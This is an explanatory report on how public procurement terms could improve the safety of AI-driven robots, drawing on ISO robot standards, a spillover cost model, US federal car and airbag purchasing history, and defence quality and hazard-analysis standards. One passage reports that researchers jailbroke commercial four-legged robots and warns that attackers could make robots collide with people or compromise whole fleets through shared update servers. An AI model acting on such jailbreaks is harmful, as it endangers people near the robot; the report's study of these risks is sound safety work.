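# Government purchasing rules and the safety of AI-driven robots

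## What public buyers can demand, and which robot safety rules already exist

Public procurement is buying by a public body under set rules, from writing the requirement to paying for the goods. Ministries, cities, armies, public hospitals and state-owned companies buy this way, and many of them use the terms of purchase to get more than a low price. If a city buys only ladders tested to a certain load, the manufacturer may find it simpler to sell the same ladders to everyone else. This spread of a public buyer's requirement to products for other customers is called spillover. A requirement becomes a de facto standard when most of the market follows it even though no law imposes it on everyone.

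AI-driven robots are a plausible case for safety demands by public buyers, because governments and state-owned companies are among their first large buyers and the safety rules for them are incomplete. These robots are a form of embodied AI, which is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a humanoid, a four-legged robot or a mobile warehouse robot. The market is growing from a small base. Firms shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Only about 7,000 were full-size humanoids, and most humanoids in use still do specialized jobs, often with a person steering them remotely. The federation lists safety standards among the obstacles to wider use.

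### How such a robot can hurt people

Falling is the hazard that sets legged robots apart. Unlike a wheeled cart, a two-legged robot falls when somebody cuts the power, because it stays upright only by constantly correcting its posture. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), written for the engineering association IEEE, reports that the average humanoid is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, and that nearly all have a shell of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic. A robot of that weight can pin a toddler or an elderly person underneath it. Pressing the emergency stop, which machine safety has relied on for decades, can therefore cause an accident.

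Factories have long protected workers from collisions by fencing off the robot arm or limiting the force with which it can press against a person. Mobile robots work without the fence. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expected humanoids to work outside fences within 18 months and found the standards far from ready. His expert works for iMerit, which sells data services to AI developers and so benefits from safety concerns, but the expert is right about the standards. The evidence on injuries is thin. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) cites several reports that injuries rose at industrial sites after AI-controlled robots arrived, though a faster pace of work could produce the same rise.

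A learned controller can fail in ways that a fence or a force limit does not address. Engineers write the rules that turn an older robot's sensor readings into movement, while a learned controller gets its rules from training on data. The newest type, the vision-language-action model, takes in camera images and a spoken or written instruction and generates motor commands much as a chatbot generates the next word. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table, so the glass breaks even though every motor works. Much of the training also happens in simulation, and behaviour that was reliable there can fail in the real world. Nobody can find such a fault by reading the program, because no line of code contains it.

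The fourth route is the robot's connection to the outside. Researchers have got past the safeguards of commercially available four-legged robots with jailbreaks, which are instructions worded so that a language model ignores its restrictions. Perlo and colleagues warn that an attacker could use this to make a robot run into people. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists collisions and unstable motion among the results of attacks on a robot's planning software. A break-in can also affect many robots at once, since a whole fleet may run the same software and get its updates from the same server.

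### Where safety can enter a purchase

Suppose a city transit authority wants to buy forty four-legged robots to inspect tunnels where maintenance crews also work. Procedures differ between countries, but most purchases of this size go through much the same steps, and the authority can ask for safety at each one.

Procurement begins with *supplier qualification*, which determines who may bid. The authority can ask for liability insurance, a quality-management system, a named safety engineer and a list of past accidents. These are easy to check, but they concern the firm and provide little information about the robot. They also favour established companies in a field with many new ones. Prather and Keller counted more than 120 companies developing humanoids.

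The *technical specification* is the part of the tender that states what the product must be or do. A bid that doesn't meet it is rejected, whatever its price, so it is the strongest place for a safety requirement, provided that somebody can test the requirement. For example, two testers can agree on whether a robot comes to rest within half a metre after an emergency stop on a ten-degree slope, but "the robot must be safe" is too vague to test. The authority can also name a published standard in the specification, which makes a voluntary standard a condition of sale.

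The buyer must then choose what proof of compliance to accept. Self-attestation, in which the supplier states that its product complies, costs almost nothing but is only as reliable as the supplier is honest and competent. Third-party certification, in which an independent body confirms compliance, costs more and requires a laboratory that knows how to test for it.

*Award scoring* ranks the remaining bids, weighing safety against price. Suppose the authority gives up to 60 points for price, 20 for safety and 20 for delivery and support. The cheapest bid gets all 60 price points, and each other bid gets 60 times the lowest price divided by its own price. Robot A costs $40,000 and gets 60 points for price and 10 for safety. Robot B costs $50,000 and gets 48 for price and all 20 for safety. If they tie on delivery and support, A wins by two points. Any safety feature the authority needs therefore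 belongs in the specification.

A *contract clause* binds the supplier after signing. It is the natural place to require incident reports, which are notices to the buyer or an authority that a product caused, or nearly caused, harm or a security breach. Clauses can also oblige the supplier to keep sensor logs, fix security holes within a set time and announce software updates in advance. Advance notice matters more for robots than for most goods, because an update can change overnight how every machine moves. If the supplier licensed the controller from another company, the buyer also needs a flow-down, a duty that the main contractor must pass on to its own suppliers. Otherwise the main contractor may be unable to explain an accident.

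Before it pays, the authority can require the delivered robot to pass an *acceptance test*. If the robot follows fixed rules, the authority can learn a lot from a modest test, since the same input gives the same movement. With a learned controller, each trial is more like a random sample from a large set of possible situations. If a robot completes *n* independent trials without a failure, the usual 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. A hundred flawless runs through the tunnel are therefore compatible with a failure rate of about one in 33. To rule out a rate worse than one in 10,000, the authority would need some 30,000 flawless runs, and it would have to start again after a major update. No buyer of forty robots will do that alone, but a shared test programme or a certificate that many buyers accept can spread the cost.

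Withholding *payment* helps a buyer enforce the clauses. A buyer that holds back a tenth of the price for a year can bargain when a defect appears in month eight, instead of relying mostly on the courts. The last resort is *suspension*, in which the authority stops using the robots, stops ordering them or bars the supplier from later tenders. This threat is weaker if the authority has few alternatives, for example because only the supplier can repair the forty robots.

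### The ISO standards

A public buyer does not have to write all its requirements from scratch, because the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, publishes safety standards for robots. These standards are voluntary until a law, a regulator or a contract refers to them. The three most important are at very different stages.

ISO (2025) published the current edition of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots, in February 2025. One part covers the robot itself and the other covers its installation in a workplace. The edition is the first major revision since 2011 and took nearly eight years, according to OEM Magazine's *ISO Publishes New Industrial Robot Safety Standards*. The revision added explicit requirements for functional safety (the reliability of the controls that prevent harm), for robots that work next to people,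 and for cybersecurity.

The standard does not cover much of what governments would buy. According to the text that ANSI, the American standards body, publishes for the first part, the standard does not apply to law enforcement, military, medical or healthcare use, to consumer products, or to service robots in places open to the public. A public warehouse or a state-owned factory can use it, but it does not cover the hazards of mobility when the robot arm is mounted on a driverless truck (ISO, 2025).

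ISO 13482 covers service robots in personal and commercial use, so it is the closest fit for a robot in a town hall or a railway station. The latest edition confirmed as published dates from 2014. Its replacement sets conditions for physical contact between robots and people, and in June 2026 ISO still listed it as a final draft awaiting formal approval. Perlo and colleagues nevertheless cite an "ISO 13482:2025", and the testing company Intertek advertises a webinar, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, on a 2026 edition. A tender that cites ISO 13482 without a year could lead to a dispute over which text applies. Both editions exclude medical use, so a hospital buying a medical robot cannot rely on either.

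ISO has no finished standard specifically for robots that must balance actively, but ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill that gap. According to the proposal text published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving about, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites. Meanwhile, balancing robots were already working in industrial facilities. In June 2026 the document was at the committee-draft stage, with ISO's experts still commenting on the text. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) by the component maker Novanta, a member of the working group, so the standard is unlikely to be finished before mid-2028.

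The forthcoming "humanoid standard" will cover less than its name suggests. It applies to workplaces where public access is barred or restricted, so a humanoid greeting visitors at a ministry would fall under ISO 13482 instead. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are controlled solely by an operator. People still often steer humanoids remotely, so a supplier could argue that its product is outside the standard for now, then add an autonomous mode in a later update. A buyer can prevent this with one sentence in the specification that requires compliance in every mode the supplier may later switch on.

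None of the three resolves the problem of learned behaviour. Perlo and colleagues find that even recent updates fail to address highly autonomous robots capable of advanced reasoning. Novanta describes a working group that wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them, because AI-driven control is changing so fast. This is a sensible way to keep a standard from being obsolete on publication, but it leaves the hard part, showing that a learned controller achieves the outcome, to whoever does the testing. ISO has begun a separate document on the datasets that developers use to train humanoids, but it was only a working draft in April 2026.

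A product safety standard is an unlikely place to find incident reporting rules. ISO's list of what the second part of ISO 10218 covers runs from design through operation to disposal, but doesn't include reporting accidents to an outside body. Workplace law fills part of this gap. American employers must report a work-related death to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration within eight hours and a hospital admission within 24. But that duty falls on the employer, not the robot's manufacturer, and it doesn't cover near misses, which can reveal a hazard before anyone is hurt.

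### What else is missing

Perlo and colleagues compared the laws and standards of the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom with a list of harms that embodied AI could cause. They found three gaps on physical safety. There is no robust process for certifying robots that move freely between homes, shops and streets. Existing consumer-safety laboratories test materials and locking mechanisms, and the researchers call it unrealistic to expect these laboratories to assess an autonomous robot. It is also undecided which regulator should be responsible.

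There are also few good benchmarks for what such robots can do and how they fail. The rules for monitoring robots after deployment are unclear, including those for "black boxes", which record what a robot sensed before an accident. However, European machinery law does require firms to keep some safety data for a year.

Their remedies rely on legislators and standards bodies. They include mandatory certification before deployment, a "model card" that describes how the developer trained the system and where it may operate, and clearer liability. The comparison leaves out China and concentrates on civilian uses, so it has little on police and military purchases. Still, a public buyer could ask for nearly everything on the list. A tender can already require a model card and a black box. Certification is harder to require, because a buyer cannot demand a certificate that no laboratory issues.

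In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026), who directs embodied AI research at an institute in Shenzhen, considers the earlier question of whether governments can see what is happening. Liu distinguishes three delays. Observational lag is the time until deployment and its effects become visible, institutional lag is the time until an authority responds with something enforceable, and distributive lag is the time until help reaches the workers and regions that lose out. Existing statistics count industrial robots per 10,000 factory workers but do not record whether a robot runs on a general AI model or which tasks it took over. China's 2026 standard system for humanoids does not fill this gap, since it sets priorities for standardization but includes no recurring reports from the field.

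Liu would have large users, integrators and platform operators file standard reports that name the system and its model version, the responsible companies, the site, the tasks and the operating hours. Liu's example scheme for warehouses also includes safety incidents. The duty to report incidents would extend up the supply chain according to what each company controls, with the model developer responsible for its part and the warehouse for the rest. Most of the paper concerns jobs, and Liu concedes that there is little direct evidence on the deployment of general-purpose robots, so the paper is an argument about what governments should be able to see, not a measurement of harm. The reporting scheme would still suit robot safety, because investigators need the model version and operating hours to calculate accident rates and compare them across suppliers.

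A government can require such reports for its own robots by contract, without new legislation. The reports won't be representative of all robots, because public robots do different work from private ones, but public uses include some of those that cause the most concern. Prather and Keller rate warehouse work as mostly manageable under existing standards, and they see some of the highest barriers in public security patrols and the close physical support of elderly and disabled people. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concern physical safety, with far fewer on cybersecurity or standardization.

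### When a buyer's term spreads

Whether a public buyer's safety term reaches private customers depends largely on what is cheapest for the manufacturer. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this.

A firm sells *N* robots a year, *G* of them to public buyers, and earns a margin of *m* on each. Public buyers now introduce a safety term. Meeting it costs the firm *F* a year for testing and paperwork, however many robots it sells, plus *c* for each robot it builds to the term. For its private customers the firm has two options. It can build their robots to the term as well, which costs *c*(*N* − *G*), or it can keep selling them the old version and pay *S* a year to maintain two product lines. It upgrades every robot if *c*(*N* − *G*) is less than *S*. And it bids for the public contracts only if they earn enough to cover everything that the bid sets in motion:

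(*m* − *c*)*G* > *F* + the smaller of *S* and *c*(*N* − *G*)

If *N* is 10,000 robots, *m* is $10,000, *F* is $1 million and *S* is $3 million, the outcome depends on the cost per robot and the size of the public order.

| Cost per robot (*c*) | Public order (*G*) | Cost of upgrading private robots | Cost of two versions | Gain from bidding | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 500 | $1.9 million | $3 million | $2.0 million | Bids and upgrades every robot |
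| $400 | 500 | $3.8 million | $3 million | $0.8 million | Bids with a separate government version |
| $200 | 200 | $1.96 million | $3 million | −$1.0 million | Does not bid |

In the top row, a government order for 5% of the firm's output leads the firm to apply the term to the other 95% too. If the cost per robot doubles, the firm applies the term only to the robots it sells to the government, and with a smaller order it doesn't bid.

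The decision to bid also depends on the firm's private robots, so comparing only (*m* − *c*)*G* with *F* gives wrong answers. With a margin of $5,000 and the other numbers from the top row, the public contracts bring in $2.4 million against $1 million in fixed costs. But a firm that bids must also spend at least $1.9 million on its private line, so it would lose at least $500,000 and doesn't bid.

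Paying a higher price raises *m* and so attracts bidders, but it does not by itself make the term spread, because *m* does not affect the firm's choice between one version and two. Pooling orders helps both to attract bidders and to spread the term. Two agencies that each want 200 robots on incompatible terms get no bid, but if they agree on a common term, their combined order of 400 leaves the firm $1.0 million ahead.

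The kind of contract term matters at least as much. A software safeguard costs almost nothing per copy, and maintaining two versions of the code is a nuisance, so it should spread easily to robots sold to private buyers. An extra sensor or a padded shell adds to the cost of every unit, so it is more likely to stay in the government version. A duty to report incidents is the easiest to confine to government contracts, because the firm can file reports for one customer and not for another without changing the product. If that is right, public buyers may find it easier to change the design of private robots than to get accidents involving those robots reported.

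The model leaves out several factors. Private customers may pay extra for a robot that meets a government's terms, which lowers the firm's net cost of upgrading the robots it sells them, or they may switch to a cheaper rival that never bid for the government contract. A firm might also fear a lawsuit from a private customer injured by a robot it had chosen not to upgrade.

The output of 10,000 robots is also generous, since the whole world bought 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025. With the other numbers from the top row unchanged, a firm that sells 1,000 a year would bid only if public orders exceeded 120 robots, or 12% of its output, compared with 3% for the larger firm. Once it bids, upgrading its remaining robots costs less than $180,000, while a second version costs $3 million. In a market this young, public buyers may find it hard to attract bidders on strict terms, but the firms that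 do bid have little reason to build a less safe robot for everyone else.

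## Cars: how US government fleet purchases led to national safety standards

The US government's car purchases are probably the closest precedent for a public buyer setting safety terms on a mass-produced machine. In the early 1960s the government had no general power to set safety standards for new cars. *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978), a study for the Department of Transportation, reports that manufacturers argued that drivers caused accidents, so a car only had to be safe in normal use, and that the courts accepted this. Car companies nearly always put styling ahead of safety, because managers believed that talking about safety hurt sales and that buyers wouldn't pay for it. Kenneth Roberts, a congressman from Alabama, opened hearings on car safety in 1956. The most important law to come out of them covered only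 the cars the government bought for itself.

### The 1964 law and the list

*Public Law 88-515*, approved on 30 August 1964, barred the federal government from buying passenger vehicles that lacked the safety devices required by the head of the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buying agency. The GSA had a year to publish its standards, which would apply to vehicles built at least one year and 90 days after publication. Combat and tactical vehicles were exempt. The law did not provide for outside testing, accident reports or fines.

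After consulting carmakers, engineers and doctors, the GSA published a draft in January 1965 in the Federal Register (1965), the government's daily journal. The final version, the General Services Administration's *Standard safety devices for automotive vehicles* (1965), followed on 30 June and took effect on 28 September 1966. The right-hand column below matches each of its 17 items by subject with the first national standards for all passenger cars, which came later.

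| Item on the GSA's 1965 list | First national standard on the same subject |
|---|---|
| Seat belt anchorages | 210 |
| Padded dashboard and sun visors | 201 |
| Recessed instruments and controls | 101, 201 |
| Impact-absorbing steering wheel and column | 203, 204 |
| Safety door latches and hinges | 206 |
| Seat anchorage | 207 |
| Four-way flasher | 108 |
| Safety glass | 205 |
| Dual braking system | 105 |
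| Standard bumper height | None |
| Standard gear order (P-R-N-D-L) | 102 |
| Windscreen wipers and washers | 104 |
| Glare-reducing surfaces | 107 |
| Exhaust emission control | None |
| Tyres and safety rims | 109, 110 |
| Back-up lights | 108 |
| Outside mirror | 111 |

An inspector could check some of these requirements in a car park, but others needed a laboratory. In the GSA's draft, a torso-shaped block weighing 75 pounds struck the steering wheel at 22 feet per second (15 miles per hour), and the force on the block could not exceed 2,500 pounds. When the car hit a barrier at 30 miles per hour, the top of the steering column could not move more than eight inches towards the driver. Each lap-belt anchorage had to withstand a pull of 2,500 pounds.

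The GSA took most of these tests from existing engineering practice. The draft cites recommended practices of the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), the industry's professional body, for the barrier crash, belt anchorages, door latches and front seats. These practices were voluntary, and manufacturers' own engineers had written much of them. The purchasing rule made them a condition of selling cars to the federal government.

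The GSA tightened the terms further in its amendment of 15 July 1966, which revised 11 items and added nine, including head restraints, roll bars, side markers and fuel tanks (Federal Register, 1966). The amendment also raised the speed of the barrier test for steering columns to 30 miles per hour. The first draft had already proposed that speed, so the GSA must have lowered it in the final version of 1965 and restored it a year later.

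### A small customer

The government was a small buyer in the car market. In *Government Could Become Nation's Shrewdest Consumer*, a column from early 1984, Ralph Nader put the GSA's fleet at 84,000 vehicles. Americans bought more than ten million new cars that year, so the GSA would have accounted for less than 1% of sales even if it had replaced its whole fleet within the year. Its share was probably about as small in the 1960s.

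The GSA couldn't make up for this by paying more, because Congress capped what it could spend. Walberg (1968), in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, reported testimony that the government could pay at most $1,500 wholesale for a new sedan. Prices were rising and bids were scarce, so the agency was considering compact cars, possibly foreign ones. The spillover model in the previous section would predict that, with so few cars at stake and a capped price, any costly feature would stay in a separate government version.

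Yet several of the costlier features reached private buyers almost at once. In 1966 Time reported that General Motors would make collapsible steering columns and independent front and rear brakes standard on all its 1967 models. American Motors planned to buy GM's columns, and Ford and Chrysler were preparing their own. That autumn almost all the new models had dual brakes, collapsible columns, four-way flashers and extra padding, according to Time's *The Safety Lines*. All four were on the GSA's list, which first applied to the 1967 model year.

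The match in timing suggests that the GSA's deadline mattered, but the manufacturers were also watching Congress and had been working on some of the features for years. Bunch and Kubacki found that work on energy-absorbing steering columns began more than eight years before the national rule. They also found that only two manufacturers used such columns before the rule, fewer than Time's report suggests. Rear seat belts show that a feature could spread without the GSA. The GSA's draft covered the anchorages but not the belts, yet Lewis (1965), in *Report From the Editor*, announced the belts as standard equipment on Chrysler, Ford and American Motors cars, with a price increase of $15 to $23.

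### From the purchase list to the law

The *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* extended federal safety standards to every new car sold in the United States. It became law on 9 September 1966, 19 days before the GSA's first standards took effect, so Congress acted before anyone could know how cars built to the GSA's standards performed in crashes. The new regulator could adopt the GSA's wording and tests, but it had no record of their results.

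The Act made that borrowing almost unavoidable by giving the Secretary of Commerce less than five months, until 31 January 1967, to issue initial standards "based upon existing safety standards". The regulator drew mainly on the GSA's texts and on a list of proposals from the manufacturers. Of the 22 original passenger-car standards in Bunch and Kubacki's table, 16 came wholly or partly from the GSA. The others had various origins. The seat belt standard, for example, came from Department of Commerce rules published in the Federal Register (1964) under a separate programme.

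Parts of the national standards closely followed the GSA's. According to Bunch and Kubacki, standard 203, on steering columns, was a rewrite of the GSA's because there was no time for anything else. It kept the 1965 draft's figures of 15 miles per hour and 2,500 pounds. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which enforces the Act, later wrote in a letter that a paragraph of standard 201 came from the GSA's clause on gear levers. That clause required a knob with a flat end of at least one square inch and a shaft that would not pierce the knob under load.

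Manufacturers had fairly little to object to, since much of the text came from their own practice. Bunch and Kubacki report that the industry disliked only one of the 22 standards, on wheel nuts and discs, which had no GSA origin. Their source, a consultant who had spent years monitoring safety rules for the manufacturers' association, gave these ratings a decade later, so they may be biased in the industry's favor. Manufacturers did sue over the first version of standard 201, and the regulator replaced it with one developed jointly with them. On most of the other standards, they complained mainly about the time allowed to comply. Chevrolet's 1968 owner's manual gives 1 January 1968 as the effective date, eleven months after the rules came out.

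### What Nader and the hearings added

Nader, a lawyer and consumer advocate, is the person most people associate with this law. His book *Unsafe at Any Speed* can't have led to the purchasing rule, because it appeared in November 1965, according to the Federal Highway Administration, more than a year after Public Law 88-515 and five months after the GSA's final list. But the rule was connected to the politics that led to the Act. Senator Abraham Ribicoff's subcommittee opened its hearings on traffic safety in March 1965, and *Federal Role in Traffic Safety* (Senate Committee on Government Operations, 1965) shows that safety in federal vehicle purchasing was among the subjects it reviewed.

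The purchasing rule could not bind private sales. The campaign and the hearings were decisive there because they put pressure on the industry that the GSA's programme would not have produced. Nader's public fight with General Motors over its Corvair model, which he said was unstable in corners, drew attention to the issue, and the Senate held further hearings in 1966. According to Time's *Set for Safety*, the industry held out against federal legislation long after Nader's book and gave way only when it was losing.

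The campaign didn't produce test procedures, and people at the time expected the GSA's procedures to fill the gap. *Looking Ahead to Safety Action*, an editorial in Automotive Fleet, predicted that the GSA's requirements would become minimums and a base for legislation. Papers Past's *Safety Legislation*, a New Zealand newspaper item from late July 1966, described 26 provisions as the expected basis of the coming American law. The GSA had extended its list to 26 items two weeks earlier.

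Congress would probably have passed a law without the GSA's list, and the regulator would then have turned directly to the SAE and the manufacturers. The list saved time and may have made the rules somewhat stricter. For example, the GSA added head restraints to its list in 1966, and a national standard followed in the next round of rules, although the industry doubted their benefits.

The Act barred states from setting their own differing standards for private cars, but it let any government require more than the national minimum in vehicles for its own use. The GSA seems not to have done so. In 1970 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommended that the GSA "again undertake" advanced standards for federal vehicles. The purchasing rule stayed in force, and the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on acquisition or purchase of motor vehicles by Federal Government*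 (2002) now states it in slightly different words.

### The airbag order

The GSA took up the idea again in the 1980s, during a long fight over airbags. The Department of Transportation had first proposed requiring them in 1969. In 1981 the Reagan administration revoked a rule on automatic crash protection before it took effect, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held the revocation unlawful. Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole signed a new rule on 11 July 1984. It required all cars to have either driver airbags or automatic seat belts by 1989, according to Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years* (2004), so manufacturers could comply without installing airbags. The rule would lapse if enough states made wearing seat belts compulsory.

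Gerald Carmen, then head of the GSA, had been pressing manufacturers since 1982 to make the cars the agency bought safer. When the GSA asked for 5,000 cars with airbags, General Motors opposed the specification, Nader wrote, while Ford was willing to supply them. Ford, the only bidder, built the cars as 1985 Tempo sedans, and the Department of Defense took another 300. In 1987 the GSA bought 1,500 more for $12 million, or $8,000 per car, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags*.

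NHTSA, not the GSA, paid the extra cost of the first 5,000 airbags, an estimated $1,050 per car, according to GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984), a review by Congress's audit office. The extra cost for the whole order was about $5 million. Ford had to test its system before delivery, and NHTSA checked the test data against federal safety standards. Having a regulator with its own engineers review the supplier's tests is stricter than self-attestation but less strict than third-party certification.

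The order was openly intended to promote airbag sales as well as to protect the cars' occupants. In remarks for the handover on 7 February 1985, *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars* (1985), Dole hoped that it would encourage manufacturers to sell airbags to anyone who wanted one, and that private fleets would follow. NHTSA would send investigators to analyse any accident involving these cars.

Roberts (1989), in *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989*, used those investigations to count 126 crashes in which a Tempo's airbag inflated, over about 250 million miles of driving. In 113 of them the driver had no injury or a minor one. Eight drivers had moderate injuries, three had serious ones, and none was hurt more severely. One Tempo driver died in a crash in which the airbag did not inflate. The car collided with a heavy truck at a closing speed of about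 95 miles per hour, and the impact destroyed its electrical system before the sensors could fire the bag. NHTSA judged the crash unsurvivable.

These figures show that the system worked, but they can't show how many lives it saved. GAO had warned in advance that the fleet was too small for statistically significant results, and a rough calculation supports this. One death in 250 million miles is consistent with a true rate from about 0.01 to 2.2 deaths per 100 million miles, at the 95% confidence level. Roberts also had no comparison group of similar cars without airbags.

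The fleet was better at exposing faults. One Tempo's airbag went off while the car was parked and empty, and a design change followed. Ford's *Owner Notification Program B61* (1988) covered corroded airbag wiring near the forward sensors in GSA cars built between January and March 1985, and Ford paid for the repairs. Both faults appeared in service, after the cars had passed their pre-delivery tests.

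Airbags then spread, partly because of the order. *Supplemental Driver Airbag System*, a paper by Ford engineers, describes how the company offered the same system to commercial fleets. Insurance companies were among the buyers. In 1988 Chrysler announced that it would make driver airbags standard on six of its models. By then the 1984 rule required every manufacturer to choose between airbags and automatic belts. The order probably influenced that choice, at least at Ford, by paying for a production run and showing that drivers and mechanics would accept the device. But some of the components came from a 1981 experimental programme, so Ford had begun the work before the GSA placed its order.

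### What carries over to robots

Four companies made most of the cars on the American market in 1966, so a list of safety requirements that all four accepted changed nearly every car on sale. Far more firms make robots, and a government is unlikely to change all their products with one purchase. Repeating the airbag order would be easier, since it needed only one willing supplier, and a market with more firms is more likely to include one. A robot buyer may also have more influence over suppliers than the GSA had. An order for 5,000 humanoids would equal most of the world's 2025 shipments of full-size machines, whereas 5,000 Tempos were a tiny share of Ford's sales.

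The GSA could move quickly in 1965 because the SAE had already worked out how to crash a car into a barrier and how hard to pull on a seat belt anchorage. Robots that balance have no comparable body of tests yet, so a buyer with the GSA's one-year deadline would have to invent many tests or limit its requirements to what existing standards cover.

The car standards covered features an inspector could see, such as mirrors and back-up lights, and others that needed a crash test, such as a steering column that collapses correctly. The GSA could rely on a crash test because every column off the same line was alike and would behave the same way years later. Much of a robot's hardware is just as uniform and stable, including padding, pinch points at the joints and the brakes on a wheeled base. Its learned controller is not, because updates change it. The GSA's rule, which gave manufacturers 15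 months' notice of any change in the requirements, did not need to make them report changes to cars the agency had already bought.

Airbags are a better guide to this problem than steering columns because an airbag stays hidden until a sensor triggers it. The worst faults in the Tempos were found only because the government tracked the cars. The Tempo's system stayed much the same for four years, so NHTSA could add up the crashes. If Ford had changed the trigger every three months, the 126 deployments would have averaged about eight per version, too few to judge any of them. To build a similar record for robots, a government would have to pool its data on each version with other buyers and secure the suppliers' cooperation through a contract clause like the one the GSA drew up for AI in 2026.

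The car case offers no example of a reporting duty imposed by a buyer spreading to private customers. Neither the 1964 law nor the GSA's list included a reporting duty. Manufacturers had to give notice of defects in private cars because Congress required it in the 1966 Act, and NHTSA's crash investigations for the airbag programme covered only the public fleets.

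## Defence contracts: quality, hazard analysis and cybersecurity

The GSA was a small customer in the car market, but the US Department of Defense is often the main or only customer for what it orders. About 200,000 companies supply it, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). The department has used its buying power to change how these companies control quality, analyse hazards and protect data, with very different results.

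### The quality standard that became ISO 9000

After the Second World War, the American military had a separate specification for each product and inspected the goods against it. According to the trade magazine Quality Digest, it then began to set a standard for the supplier's whole quality system. If it evaluated a contractor's procedures, it could inspect the products less. The result was *Quality Program Requirements* (1959), better known as MIL-Q-9858.

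The six-page document required the contractor to set up a quality control system that would make its goods meet the contract, under the surveillance of a government representative. The representative could disapprove the programme whenever the contractor's procedures did not achieve their objectives, according to *MIL-Q-9858 Quality Program Requirements*, a page by the standards seller Document Center. The buyer's own staff therefore did the checking, and they could do it at any time during the contract.

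NATO adopted requirements similar to the standard's in the late 1960s, and Britain's Ministry of Defence issued its own version, Defence Standard 05-21, in 1973. In 1979 BSI published BS 5750 for firms in any industry, and ISO drew heavily on it for the ISO 9000 series of 1987. A 1994 study for the Government of Canada calls British defence procurement a catalyst in this process. Hundreds of thousands of organizations with no military business now hold a certificate to ISO 9001, the main standard in the series.

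The defence quality requirement spread because almost nothing in it was military. Any factory can document its procedures, calibrate its gauges and record how it handled a defect, and a firm that does so for one customer has little reason to run a worse system for the others. Independent certification also helped, because one audit could satisfy many buyers. But the spread took 28 years, from 1959 to 1987, and the requirement applied to the firm, not the product. A robot maker with a certified quality system can still consistently build a dangerous robot.

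In August 1995, over a year sooner than planned, the Pentagon took its own quality standard, MIL-Q-9858, out of active use and named the commercial standards ISO 9001 or 9002 as the preferred system for its suppliers, according to Quality Digest's *International Standards*. The Department of Defense's *Quality Program Requirements* (1995), an amendment issued that September, states that a contractor using the ISO standards did not need certification, which involves a commercial audit.

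### The Perry memorandum

Few military requirements spread like this one. Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996) reports that the Pentagon was trying to get rid of more than 30,000 specifications that only the military used. Defense Secretary William Perry said that "we cannot afford the cost of a separate defense industrial sector". He believed the specifications had isolated defence suppliers from the rest of American business. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Perry Begins Overhaul of Defense Procurement*, this led to higher costs, slower responses and technology older than that in new commercial products.

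Defense Secretary William Perry's memorandum *Specifications & Standards* (29 June 1994) told the armed services to buy to performance and commercial standards, and to use military specifications only as a last resort. GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1994) gave reason to doubt that this would work, as it found that the Pentagon had been trying for more than 20 years to rely less on military specifications, with modest success.

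The spillover model explains how the split could arise. Detailed military specifications raised the cost of each unit, which favours a separate government version. Under many defence contracts the Pentagon reimbursed the supplier's costs, including those of the separate production line, so suppliers had little reason to merge it with their commercial one. Similarly, a government that pays generously for a special, safer robot could get a good machine for itself without affecting the ones sold to warehouses.

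The reform also applied to existing contracts. Some factories ran several management systems for the same purpose, so the Department of Defense issued a follow-up memo ordering changes for a whole facility at a time. In a later memo, the department counted at least 140 facilities that had moved to ISO 9000.

The withdrawal of the military standards also left a gap, which the big aerospace contractors filled by imposing their own supplementary requirements on suppliers, according to *Aerospace Basic Quality System Standard* (1997). A small supplier could therefore face more paperwork after the government stepped back, because the government's single requirement had limited the contractors' own demands. The industry responded with one common standard that built on ISO 9001 and added the requirements of the Pentagon, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration.

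### Hazard analysis under MIL-STD-882

A quality system keeps a product true to its design, but the design itself may be dangerous. MIL-STD-882, which dates from 1969, addresses hazards in the design. The current text is revision E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), as amended by Change 1 of 27 September 2023, which is available as the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). A replacement is in preparation, and a briefing published by NDIA (2024), the defence industry's association, reports that a working group found 62 gaps in revision E and sets out a path to revision F. An Air Force (2026) supplement of 1 May was still based on revision E.

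The contractor lists every hazard it can identify and rates each one for severity and probability, which together give the risk level. Severity has four levels. An accident that could kill or totally and permanently disable someone is catastrophic, one that could cause a permanent partial disability is critical, one that could cause at least one lost workday is marginal, and anything less is negligible. Probability runs from frequent to improbable, and the standard gives example figures for the life of a single item.

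| Probability over one item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
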